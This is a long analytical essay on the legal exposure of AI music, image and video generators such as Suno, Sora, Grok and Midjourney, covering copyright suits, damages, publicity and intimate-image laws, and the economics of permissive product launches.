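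- By February 2026, its annual recurring revenue had passed $300 million.
- In June 2026, it raised $400 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion, while Universal and Sony were still suing.
- At the v6 launch in September, it had more than 2 million paying subscribers, and more than 100 million people had used it at some point.

The valuation more than doubled in about seven months, so the lawsuits did not frighten investors away. The Warner deal does not account for all of the increase, because the business was growing fast anyway. The figures also can't show whether people cancelled over the caps. Outsiders could tell only if Suno published subscriber numbers or revenue from after September.

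### Who gets the settlement money

Record companies own most of the recordings, so they could sue, settle and license. The musicians who played on them had much less say. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued Warner and Universal, alleging that the labels had licensed its members' work for AI training without their consent and withheld the settlement money from them. Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) describes the lawsuit as a fight between artists and their own labels over how to divide the proceeds.

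Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, told staff in September that its "artists and songwriters will share in revenue" from Suno's subscribers, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026). This only partly answers the union, because Kyncl was describing future income from v6, whereas the lawsuit concerns money from the settlements. He also referred to artists and songwriters, and a session guitarist is often neither under the contract for a recording. Suno pays the rightsholders, who distribute the money, so a musician's share depends on a label agreement that may predate AI music by decades.

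Under Warner's deals with Suno and Udio, artists decide whether AI songs may use their voice or likeness, and songwriters have a say over remixes. Complete Music Update points out that Warner seeks creators' consent only for these uses. Creators' organisations in the United States and Britain want the same choice over training. Warner's position is defensible in law if its contracts give it the right to license the recordings, but then the company decides whether to opt in, not the person who made the music. Believe's arrangement is closer to what the organisations want, because it covers artists who agree to take part.

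Some musicians have sued Suno directly. Independent artists filed a proposed class action over model training in June 2025, and the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three others filed one in September 2026 over the alleged commercial use of their names and likenesses. Suno says Isbell's claims are without merit. In June it also launched a grant programme called Spark to attract unsigned musicians. According to ArtistDirect, musicians who accept a grant may not publicly criticise Suno or its products.

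## What non-commercial use does to legal exposure

Other generators have terms like Suno's rule that free songs are for personal use only, and people who post generated clips often say they make no money from them. "Non-commercial" can mean that a user earns nothing, that a company's terms forbid users to earn anything, or that data or model weights are licensed for research. Each affects a different party's legal exposure. A company can earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year from subscriptions even if all its subscribers are hobbyists.

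Non-commercial terms usually affect a company's legal exposure less than the user's purpose or a research purpose, which can matter a lot more, depending on the law. "Personal use only" is a contract between the company and the user. It gives the company a claim against a user who sells the output, and it may be some evidence that the company didn't want people to infringe. But a company can't license what it doesn't own, and neither Disney nor a stranger in a photograph agreed to those terms.

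### Users who earn nothing

Copyright infringement in the United States doesn't require profit. The owner has the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute a work, and anyone who does these things without permission or a legal excuse infringes. Record companies sued Joel Tenenbaum, a student who had shared 30 songs online for free, and a jury awarded them $675,000. The federal appeals court in Boston upheld the award in 2013. The same court would hear any appeal in the labels' cases against Suno.

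A user's main defense is fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on its market. *OpenAI's "Sora" Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* explains that, under the first factor, judges are more likely to excuse non-profit and educational uses than commercial ones.

Private users' best precedent is *Sony v. Universal* (1984), in which film studios tried to hold Sony liable for its Betamax video recorder. The Supreme Court found that most owners recorded broadcasts to watch once later, and that this was fair use even though they copied whole programmes. It also presumed commercial copying to be unfair and non-commercial copying to be fair, so a copyright owner who objected to non-commercial copying had to show that some harm to the market was likely.

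Ten years later, *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* weakened the presumption against commercial copying. The rap group 2 Live Crew had sold a parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", and the Court held that the sales were only one consideration. The more a new work transforms the original, by giving it a new purpose or meaning, the less its commercial character matters. By the same reasoning, someone who copies a work without profit or transformation may have a weaker defence than someone who sells a parody of it.

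*Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023) matters most for generators because the Court ruled on only one particular use. The Andy Warhol Foundation had licensed Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, to a magazine publisher for $10,000. The first fair use factor favoured Goldsmith because both pictures served to illustrate magazine stories about Prince and the foundation was charging for its version. The Court expressed no opinion on whether Warhol had acted lawfully when he made the portrait.

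The same clip can be fair use in one setting and not in another. Someone who makes a SpongeBob video and shows it to a friend is in much the same position as a Betamax owner taping television at home. Posting the video to a public feed is more like broadcasting, and a studio that licenses its characters for short clips could argue that the post competes with those clips. Studios rarely sue fans for either, so a user's lack of profit often matters less as a defence than as a reason not to sue.

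### The company's own purpose

A company that runs a hosted generator may copy protected work when it trains the model and when it delivers the result. Users take no part in the training. Suno copied recordings to build a product it sells, and that copying is the same whether the user is a hobbyist or an advertising agency.

A photocopying case is a useful precedent for the finished output. Michigan Document Services, a copy shop, sold packs of book excerpts to university students and argued that the students could lawfully have made the copies themselves. In 1996 a federal appeals court rejected this argument because the shop was itself copying to make money. Unlike its competitors, it did not pay publishers for permission. A generator that charges for pictures of Batman looks a lot like that shop, even if all its customers use the pictures only for themselves.

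Companies can cite *Cartoon Network v. Cablevision* (2008) in their defence. Cablevision let customers record television programmes on its computers, and the appeals court in New York held that the customer who ordered a recording made the copy. If a judge treated a generator the same way, the user would be the maker of the picture, and the user's purpose would count. The comparison seems factually weak to me, since a Cablevision customer chose an existing programme for the machine to record, whereas a user who types "Batman" supplies one word and the model produces the drawing.

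 Appeals courts do not appear to have settled the point for generators.

A free plan doesn't make the company's purpose much less commercial. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court explained that the question is whether the user stands to profit from a work without paying the customary price, even if money isn't the only motive. Suno can profit from its free plan because it advertises the paid ones and supplies data on what listeners prefer.

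Training may still be fair use for a commercial company if it is transformative enough. Two federal judges in California accepted versions of this argument for language models in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge found that the training was fair use but that Anthropic's library of pirated books was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Meta won because the plaintiffs had too little evidence of harm, but the judge thought that a flood of generated works could often hurt the market for human ones. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rightsholders, disputes much of this in a brief against OpenAI. It argues that training is not transformative, that a market for training licences already exists, and that knowingly using pirated copies should count heavily against fair use.

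### Liability for what users make

A company can also face secondary liability for infringement that someone else commits. The user's purpose can help the company here, because the company is not secondarily liable if the user's copying is fair. Sony won the Betamax case partly because most home recording was fair. The recorder therefore had substantial lawful uses, and selling it did not make Sony liable for recordings that infringed.

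The Supreme Court narrowed contributory infringement, one kind of secondary liability, on 25 March 2026. Music companies had sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices about customers who pirated songs. Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026) reports their argument that Cox kept repeat offenders for their fees while cutting off customers who didn't pay. A jury had awarded the companies $1 billion. The Court ruled for Cox and held that a provider is contributorily liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement", as Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* quotes the opinion. A copyright owner can prove this intent in two ways, by showing that the company encouraged infringement or that it sold a service tailored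 to it.

All the justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justice Sotomayor would have kept the older test, which asked whether a company had materially contributed to the infringement (AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026)). Under the majority's rule, a company that launches a video generator and learns within a day that users are making Pikachu clips is not a contributory infringer just because it knows. This makes a permissive launch safer from contributory infringement claims, though not from other claims. A general generator is also hard to call tailored to infringement because it has many lawful uses. A fine-tuned variant that draws only one studio's character would be much easier to describe that way.

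Vicarious liability, the other main kind, doesn't depend on intent. It applies when a company has the right and ability to stop an infringement and a direct financial interest in it. Cox had already defeated this claim in the appeals court, as the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* notes, so the Supreme Court did not need to decide it. Generators may be more exposed than internet providers because a company that runs a hosted service can filter every request, and adding a filter after complaints is good evidence that it had the ability all along. Financial interest is harder to prove, since subscribers usually pay the same price whatever they make. The studios would have to show that famous characters attract customers.

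Midjourney, an image generator that Disney and Universal sued in June 2025, is testing these limits. In July 2026 it asked the judge to reject the contributory claim because of the Cox decision, an argument that had already worked for OpenAI (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Citing Supreme Court’s decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment*, 2026). Midjourney says there is no evidence that it encouraged users to make protected material (Mealey's, *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case*, 2026). The studios replied in August that the motion ignores their vicarious claim and that their complaints are "replete with allegations" of Midjourney's intent (MLex, *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney*, 2026). The judge does not appear to have ruled on the motion. Even if Midjourney wins it completely, the company would still face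 the claim that it copied the characters itself.

The recent rulings in the case concern evidence. In June, the court refused to make the studios disclose the prompts they tried that did not produce the pictures in their complaint (Tushnet's *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026)). Tushnet, a copyright scholar, thinks this matters for fair use, presumably because failed attempts could help Midjourney show that copies are hard to get. On 29 September, a magistrate judge approved an agreement that requires Midjourney to copy all the images and videos behind versions 4 to 8 of its model into storage that the studios' lawyers control (PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026)). Similar access led to the record labels' second lawsuit against Suno.

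In May 2026, after the Cox decision, another California judge let studios proceed with their claims against the Chinese company MiniMax. The judge found it plausible that MiniMax had infringed both directly and secondarily, because its Hailuo generator made near-perfect likenesses of the studios' characters (Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026)). At this stage, a judge decides only whether the claims could succeed if the studios prove their facts.

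### What Suno could owe

American copyright owners can choose to claim statutory damages without proving any loss. The law sets these at $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The labels' two lawsuits against Suno cover 560 and 60,202 recordings.

| Award for each recording | First lawsuit (560) | Second lawsuit (60,202) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $750, the usual minimum | $420,000 | $45.2 million |
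| $30,000, the maximum without wilfulness | $16.8 million | $1.81 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $84 million | $9.03 billion |

The top figure is well above the $5.4 billion at which investors valued Suno in June, but it is unlikely. A jury chooses the amount within the range, and the amounts in past cases have varied widely. Tenenbaum's $22,500 a song would cost Suno about $1.35 billion in the second lawsuit. The jury in the Cox case chose roughly $99,830 a work, which would come to about $6 billion. Anthropic settled with book authors in 2025 for $1.5 billion, or around $3,000 a book, and that rate would cost Suno about $181 million. The settlement is probably the most realistic guide if both sides would rather avoid a trial, though the labels may think their catalogues are worth more.

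Suno could also dispute the number of works, because the law treats all the parts of a compilation as one work. The federal appeals court in New York applied this rule to albums in 2010, but in 2016 it allowed separate awards for songs that the labels had also sold individually. Labels now sell nearly every song individually, so the rule probably won't reduce the number much.

Earning nothing does not lower the minimum, as Tenenbaum's case showed. Courts must waive statutory damages for non-profit schools, libraries and archives that reasonably believed their copying was fair use, but Suno does not qualify. An infringer who had no reason to know that the copying was unlawful may pay as little as $200 a work, which would reduce the minimum in the second lawsuit to about $12 million. Suno has pleaded innocent infringement, but that will be hard to reconcile with downloading millions of commercial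 recordings.

Statutory damages are also generally available only to owners who registered the work with the Copyright Office before the infringement began, or within three months of publishing it. Record companies routinely do this, but many independent musicians don't. Without timely registration, a musician has to prove actual losses or trace the company's profits to one song, which may cost more than the claim is worth. A company therefore risks far more by copying a major label's songs than an unsigned singer's.

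### The YouTube claim and Suno's defence

The second lawsuit also accuses Suno of bypassing YouTube's technical protection to get the recordings. American law forbids anyone to bypass a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, whatever they do with the work afterwards. The damages are $200 to $2,500 per act. If a court counted one act per recording, the total would be between $12 million and $151 million, on top of the copyright damages.

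This claim could survive even if Suno won on fair use. The appeals court in New York reasoned in 2001 that the ban on bypassing access controls applies regardless of what someone then does with the work, though other courts have read the ban more narrowly. Suno's better argument may be that the cipher doesn't control access. Anyone can watch a YouTube video for free, so Suno can argue that the cipher only prevents copying, and the law doesn't forbid individuals to bypass controls of that kind.

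In its answer of 20 October, Suno denied that taking audio from YouTube for training was unlawful. Its main defence is fair use. It says any copying took place in a back-end process that the public never sees, to make a new product (PayAuthors, *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit*, 2026). Suno also accuses the labels of misusing copyright to extend a monopoly over music, and says they lack standing to bring the YouTube claim.

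Suno's licences may weaken its fair use defence. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), which the Copyright Alliance cites, an appeals court ruled against an oil company whose scientists photocopied journal articles for their research, partly because publishers had a workable system for selling permission. Suno now pays Warner and others for training music, which makes it harder to argue that no market for such licences exists. Suno can reply that the market grew out of lawsuits and didn't exist when it copied the recordings. A rule that counted every settlement as proof of a market would also punish companies for settling.

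None of this will be decided soon. On 30 October, Suno asked the court to pause the second case until it rules on fair use in the first, where the main motions are due by 22 June 2027 (PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026)). The labels' other big case, against Udio, has also become two lawsuits. Sony filed the second after a New York court refused to let it expand the first (Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*), and the theoretical maximum damages in the second are $4.5 billion.

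### Germany and the research exception

On 31 July 2026, a Munich court ruled that Suno had no right to process songs by artists whom GEMA, the German music licensing body, represents. The songs came from YouTube and included work by Alphaville. Suno must disclose the revenue it made from the infringement and pay damages that the court has yet to set, according to Claims Journal's *German Court Rules AI Music Firm Suno Broke Copyright Rules* (2026). Suno disagreed with the ruling and said it was considering an appeal.

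German law sets no fixed damages per work. A court can base damages on the infringer's profits or on what a licence would have cost, so the company's earnings affect how much it owes, but its users' purpose does not. European law lets countries allow individuals to make private copies for ends that are neither directly nor indirectly commercial, but a company can't claim that exception for itself.

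European companies have another route in the exceptions for text and data mining, the analysis of large numbers of works by computer. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive contains two. One lets research organisations and cultural institutions copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and owners can't opt out. The other lets anyone, including companies, copy such works for mining unless the owner has reserved the right.

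The case of LAION, a German non-profit, shows how far the research exception goes. LAION published a free dataset of links to several billion images with their captions, and Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on part of it. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures to check that it matched its caption. In September 2024, a Hamburg court held that the download counted as research, even though compiling a dataset is only a first step towards new knowledge. Companies could also use the dataset, but the court held that this did not matter because LAION gave it away and no company controlled LAION. An appeals court upheld the outcome in December 2025.

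Critics call this arrangement data laundering. A non-profit collects works under an exception for research, a company supplies money or computing power, and the result is a commercial product made without anyone buying a licence. The directive is meant to prevent the worst version of this by excluding any organisation over which a company has decisive influence and whose results it gets preferential access to, but a company doesn't need preferential access when the results are free to everyone.

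The legal reply is that LAION's exception covers only LAION's own copying. Its dataset contains links, so a company that trains on it has to download the pictures again and justify that copying itself. The practical reply is that open datasets let outsiders check what goes into a model, which they can't do when companies collect their data in private. I find the legal reply convincing for links but less so for finished models.

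If a university trains a model for research and a company then builds a product on the weights, the company may never copy any pictures itself. Whether it infringes then depends on whether the weights contain copies. A Munich court held in November 2025 that OpenAI's models contained memorised song lyrics, while a British trial judge decided the same month that Stable Diffusion's weights were not a copy of the photographs used to train it.

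### Faces and voices

In the United States, a person's face and voice are protected mostly by state publicity rights, since copyright doesn't cover them, and many of these rights require a commercial use. California's statute covers the use of someone's name, voice or likeness on products or in advertising, and New York's covers advertising and trade. Someone who makes a humiliating clip of a neighbour and posts it for fun probably falls outside both statutes. The neighbour might still sue for defamation or invasion of privacy, but these claims have their own requirements, such as a false statement of fact.

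Earning nothing from a fake helps a user most against publicity rights claims, though for a poor reason. Publicity rights developed around celebrities who objected to others making money from their fame, whereas a private person usually objects to the fake existing at all.

The company doesn't share the protection a user gets from non-commercial use, because it sells the service. In 2025, a federal judge let voice actors who sued Lovo over clones of their voices go ahead with their New York publicity claims. They and the musicians who joined Jason Isbell in suing Suno still have to show that the company they sued used their identities, not merely that a customer could.

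Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which took effect in July 2024, removed much of the commercial requirement. Anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public, knowing that the person did not authorise it, is liable even if they earn nothing. The Act also covers anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce people's likenesses or voices without authorisation. Such tools include a fine-tuned variant that imitates one singer, but probably not ElevenLabs' software, which is also used for audiobooks, dubbing and helping people who have lost their own voices.

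The NO FAKES bill would create a similar right nationwide, giving every individual control over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. People and companies would be liable for producing or distributing unauthorised replicas (Donaldson, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, 2026), and platforms would have to remove them (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). The version introduced in 2025 treated tools much as Tennessee does, covering products primarily designed to copy specific people without permission. A company offering a general-purpose generator could therefore fall outside the rule on tools but still be liable for a replica the generator produces.

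The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, but it has not become law. Its sponsors will have to start again if both houses haven't passed it before the present Congress ends in early January 2027. Civil liberties groups objected to earlier versions because a platform that fears liability may remove lawful parody along with the fakes. The 2025 bill had exceptions for news, commentary and satire, but a platform would have to judge quickly whether a clip qualified.

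### Intimate images

Laws on intimate images apply to commercial and non-commercial use alike. The victim suffers the same harm whether or not the maker sold the picture.

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people online without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of minors. For images of adults, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm. This Act does not punish an adult who makes a fake of another adult and keeps it private. Companies mainly face a separate duty to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Grok's account on X published the images it edited, but prosecutors have not tested whether Grok's owner "knowingly" published them.

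The law in England and Wales goes further. Sharing an intimate image without consent is an offence whatever the motive, and since early 2026, creating or requesting such an image without consent has also been an offence. Users therefore can't defend themselves by saying that the picture was a joke or that nobody else saw it. The definition of an intimate image includes pictures of people wearing only underwear. These offences are aimed at individuals, while Ofcom enforces the duties of platforms such as X.

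A European Union regulation of 8 July 2026 amended the AI Act to prohibit supplying or using AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. The ban followed months of pressure from AI Forensics, AlgorithmWatch and others for action on Grok, and has applied since 2 December 2026.

 The German group AlgorithmWatch (2026) had argued for the change on the ground that earlier European rules mainly dealt with how such images spread.

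The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives two ways a company can break the ban by supplying a system. The first is to supply a system intended to make the prohibited images, such as a nudification app. The second is to supply a system without reasonable and adequate safeguards when the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification. A safeguard counts as adequate if it matches the state of the art and demonstrably works. The company must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

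The second of these rules is close to a legal definition of a permissive launch, since it depends on whether the misuse was foreseeable and whether better safeguards existed. A company can't defend itself by saying it planned to add the filter later. It can't rely on a free plan either, because the AI Act's definition of a provider includes companies that supply a system free of charge (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Prohibited AI Practices*). Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

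Private users, however, mostly fall outside the European ban. It applies to "deployers", a term that covers companies but excludes people who use a system for a personal, non-professional activity. Someone who makes a nude image from a classmate's photograph at home would instead be subject to national criminal law, which still varies between member states.

The ban also does not cover much of what caused the outcry over Grok. It covers images of exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, and its recitals exclude realistic images of partly undressed people whose intimate parts are not showing. An edit that puts a woman in a bikini, a very common kind of Grok picture in late December, is probably legal under this provision. Lawmakers had reason to limit the ban, since a broader rule could have caught swimwear advertisements and virtual fitting rooms, but a rule based on consent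 would have separated those cases just as well.

Enforcement is also uncertain, a concern Tech Policy Press raised before the ban took effect (*EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*). The same regulation gives the EU's AI Office sole responsibility for systems built into very large online platforms (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)), which would seem to include Grok on X. National authorities will be largely responsible for small nudification sites, which change names and countries easily.

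The table covers a user who earns nothing and a company that profits from the service.

| Law | Does non-commercial use help the user? | Does it help the company? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US fair use | Somewhat, most of all for private copying | Not for the company's own copying |
| US secondary liability | Only through fair use | Yes, if it makes the users' copying fair |
| US statutory damages | No, the minimum still applies | No |
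| US ban on bypassing access controls | No | No |
| European private copying exceptions | Yes, within national limits | No |
| EU research exception | Only for research organisations | No, but companies may mine works whose owners have not opted out |
| California and New York publicity statutes | Often | Rarely, because the company sells the service |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | No, if the user knowingly publishes an unauthorised voice or likeness | No, but general-purpose tools may escape |
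| NO FAKES bill (not yet law) | No | No |
| Take It Down Act, criminal provisions | No | No |
| Intimate-image offences in England and Wales | No | No |
| EU nudification ban | Yes, though national criminal law may still apply | No, free services count too |

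## Why a permissive launch can pay, and what makes firms reverse it

In June 2026 investors put another $400 million into Suno, even though it could in theory owe the record labels more than investors think the company is worth. That can be a sensible bet because users arrive within weeks of a launch, while a court may take years to order a payment, and the payment may be small. Some companies also say they launch with few limits because they need to learn from real users, and some executives object to the limits themselves.

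### Attention and growth

Grok gained users quickly while its limits were loose. Average daily downloads of the app rose 72% worldwide in the first 19 days of January 2026, compared with the same days of December. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin of the Washington Post, cites this figure from the market research company Sensor Tower. Grok, which had been dozens of places below ChatGPT among free iPhone apps, climbed into the top ten. But Musk was also promoting a new Grok model at the time, and X began restricting the image tools partway through those 19 days, so the images may explain only part of the rise.

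Former employees told the Post that xAI had been pursuing this kind of growth for months. Musk promoted a measure called "user active seconds", which records how long people spend talking to the chatbot. xAI released flirtatious AI companions and stopped advising staff to skip sexual material when labeling training data. Some of these employees spoke anonymously, and neither Musk nor xAI answered the reporters' detailed questions.

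Two former employees later told The Information, a technology news site, that more than half of Grok's traffic involved adult material, according to Herald Business. If they are right, a strict filter on every version of Grok would have cut much of its traffic. That may be why the separate app kept functions that the account on X lost, though xAI has not given this as its reason.

Sora 2 reached the top of Apple's App Store while it was still invite-only, PetaPixel's *OpenAI Backtracks on Copyright Policy for Sora 2 After Wild Videos Appear* reported. In Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *After successful Sora PR, Sam Altman switches from opt out*, the law professor Ed Lee pointed to a pattern in OpenAI's launches as the basis for suspecting a publicity stunt, which OpenAI denies.

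### A stronger position in negotiations

Suno launched without licences from record companies. Before the labels sued, early investor Antonio Rodriguez said he probably wouldn't have invested if Suno had already had deals with record companies, because it "needed to make this product without the constraints". He knew that the labels might sue and called this "the risk we had to underwrite", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno could get sued by the record business*. Suno's founders may have seen things differently.

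Ten million people made music with Suno in its first eight months, although the company had only 12 employees in early 2024. By February 2026 users of Suno and Udio had put millions of songs online, and WBUR (2026) reported that the companies' leaders were trying to negotiate with the labels. A label gives up far more income by refusing a startup with 2 million subscribers than by refusing one with no customers.

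Klay, another music startup, signed licences with all three major labels before opening its service to the public. In a September 2026 note to staff that Axios obtained, Warner's chief executive said revenue would grow as partners including Klay launched their platforms. By then Suno was already sharing subscription revenue with Warner. Udio also launched without licences but ended up with a closed service and no downloads, so launching first doesn't guarantee good terms. Suno's paying customers probably mattered more to its terms than launching first did.

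### Slow courts and competition

People without a trade body can wait a long time for a court to rule. Four people who say Grok made sexualised images of them are suing xAI in San José, and the company has asked the judge to pause the case while it seeks to move it to Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. Many defendants would do the same, so the request doesn't show that xAI was counting on delay when it launched the image tools. But delay still gives a company time to raise money and find customers.

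Virginia's lawsuit puts more weight on competition. According to OPB, it accuses Musk's companies of removing standard safeguards to push a "lagging product". David Evan Harris, who worked on responsible AI at Meta until 2023, made a broader argument to the Post, saying that companies were loosening image generators' limits on depicting real people because they wanted to show user growth and products people would pay for.

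Competition can't be the whole explanation for permissive launches, because ChatGPT and Gemini had stricter limits than Grok and were still ahead of it. Competition better explains why a company that has fallen behind would take the risk. OpenAI was in a different position with Sora because it had the world's most popular chatbot but was new to social video.

### Small safety teams

Comparable safety teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people, according to the Post's sources. Former employees told The Information that xAI's team had about six people late in 2025 and had since shrunk, while other accounts put it at two or three. These counts may cover different dates or different jobs, but either would be small for a company that was generating 10 billion images a month in early 2026, according to SpaceX's listing documents.

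Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that users could make illegal sexual images, and some had trouble working out whom to contact at xAI. Starting in spring 2025, one person who worked on Grok's image generator often saw requests to undress people, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. X also relied on a database of known images to find child sexual abuse material, which meant it couldn't match pictures Grok had just made.

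A small team can explain why a known problem stays unsolved, but managers decide how large the team is. xAI advertised new safety jobs after the scandal, so it could presumably have hired earlier. Staffing explains even less about Sora, because OpenAI had about 90 people in its legal department, some working directly with product teams, and still chose the opt-out rule.

### What the companies say they believe

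In his post of 3 October 2025, Altman wrote that Sora users were making many more videos each than OpenAI had expected, often for very small audiences, so the company would have to find a way to charge for the videos.

OpenAI could hardly have learned how many videos people would make without letting them make some, although a smaller trial might have been enough. Its belief in learning from use may therefore explain why it released the app early. That belief doesn't explain the default for characters, because OpenAI could have foreseen the studios' objection.

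Musk's stated position is closer to a principle. He founded xAI partly to offer an alternative to chatbots he considers "woke", and from the start the company promoted Grok as willing to answer questions that other systems reject. In January, Musk said Grok's "operating principle" was to obey the law of each country or state. He also said that in the United States, with its adult setting on, Grok would show some nudity of imaginary adults, much as an R-rated film does. SpaceX said in its listing documents that modes such as "Spicy" were designed to be less reserved, according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*.

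The reasonable view that adults should be able to make any legal picture they like doesn't cover undressing a real person in an uploaded photograph, which xAI says it strictly prohibits. Musk attributed unexpected results to "adversarial hacking" of prompts and promised to fix such bugs immediately. His explanation fits poorly with the former employee's estimate, which concerned plain requests made months earlier.

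### The Paris prosecutors' suspicion

French prosecutors suspected that the Grok controversy "may have been deliberately generated" to raise the value of X and xAI before the planned stock market listing of the company formed by merging xAI with SpaceX. On 17 March 2026 they alerted the US Justice Department and contacted the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American financial markets. They confirmed this four days later, after Le Monde reported it, according to BNN Bloomberg's *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value*.

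According to Le Monde, prosecutors interpret several of Musk's posts from the height of the controversy as incitement to make non-consensual images. In some of them, Musk expressed delight at Grok's ability to undress people. The prosecutors also noted that X was losing momentum at the time.

The Justice Department refused to help. *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk* (Petrequin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that department officials accused France of using criminal law to interfere with an American business. Musk, who had called an earlier search of X's Paris offices a "political attack", welcomed the refusal. He did not attend a voluntary interview on 20 April.

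In May the case passed to investigating judges. Prosecutors asked them to place Musk, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, a step that precedes any trial in France, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The wider case also covers X's algorithms and the distribution of child sexual abuse material. In late August Johanna Brousse, head of the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk's formal investigation in a forthcoming book, according to Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*, so the judges had apparently not yet taken that step.

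There is little public evidence that Musk planned the controversy or had the listing in mind. His posts show only that he enjoyed the attention, and the downloads show only that Grok gained from it. The scandal also gave investors a reason to worry, because SpaceX warned in its prospectus that it could lose access to some markets as a result of the inquiries, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery* (2026). A simpler explanation is that Musk saw Grok becoming more popular and was slow to stop something that seemed to be helping.

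### A simple model

A company that considered only money could compare a permissive launch with a restricted one by using this rule. The permissive launch pays if

G − R > pD / (1 + r)^t

G is the extra profit from the open period, compared with launching with limits. R is the cost of adding the limits later. D is the damages the company might have to pay, and p is the chance that it pays them. The delay before payment is t years, and r is the discount rate, the yearly return the company could earn on its money in the meantime. Dividing the payment by (1 + r)^t gives its value today.

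Suppose, with invented figures, that G is $500 million, R is $100 million, r is 10% and t is three years. The left side is then $400 million, and a dollar due in three years is worth about 75 cents today. If D is $84 million, the most the labels could win for the recordings named in their first lawsuit against Suno, the right side is at most about $63 million, so the launch pays even if the company is certain to lose. If D is $9.03 billion, the theoretical maximum in the second lawsuit, the launch pays only if p is below about 6%.

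The delay matters far less than the number of recordings. If the second case took six years, the break-even chance would rise from about 6% to about 8%. The labels could add so many recordings only because the first case had given them access to Suno's training data. A company that can keep its training data secret therefore faces a much smaller D, so rules that force disclosure may deter permissive launches more than faster trials would.

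SpaceX has published a real figure to compare with D. In August 2026 it recorded $354 million for litigation losses that it considers probable and can reasonably estimate, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). Its disputes involve privacy and intellectual property as well as Grok's sexualised images, according to Swift's *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (2026). With the invented values, a company would break even if it were certain to pay $532 million, so it could absorb a loss of $354 million. But nobody outside SpaceX knows the true G for Grok, and the $354 million leaves out losses that the company thinks unlikely or can't estimate. Oregon and Virginia also sued after SpaceX published the figure.

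The model assumes the company can pay whatever a court orders, but a startup usually can't. Suno was reportedly worth $500 million when it raised $125 million in 2024, and a $9 billion judgment would have bankrupted it. Its investors could have lost only what they put in, so a $9 billion judgment was no worse for them than a $1 billion one, whereas SpaceX has far more to lose than Suno did.

A company's behavior also affects whether it has to pay and how much. A plaintiff trying to prove wilful infringement, which allows higher damages, could use evidence that an investor had expected lawsuits. Internal warnings can similarly help plaintiffs in other kinds of case.

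The model's most serious omission is harm to people who can't sue. The woman in an edited photograph may not know who made it or have money for a lawyer, and a small musician may never discover that a company copied a song. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100,000 people each suffered $5,000 in harm. Their losses would total $500 million, more than the company's $400 million gain, but if none of them sued, the company would count the launch as a success. The formula also omits criminal penalties, court orders to stop and the loss of whole markets.

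### How quickly companies restricted their products

The table counts from the public launch to the first restriction that the company is known to have applied.

| Product | Launch | First restriction | Days between | Who pressed | What they could threaten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ElevenLabs voice cloning | 23 January 2023 | Payment rule, by 1 February 2023 | 9 at most | Journalists and others alarmed by the clips | Bad publicity |
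| Suno | About September 2023 | Download limits, 3 September 2026 | About 1,100 | Record labels | Damages and refusal of licences |
| Udio | April 2024 | No downloads, October 2025 | About 570 | Record labels | Damages and refusal of licences |
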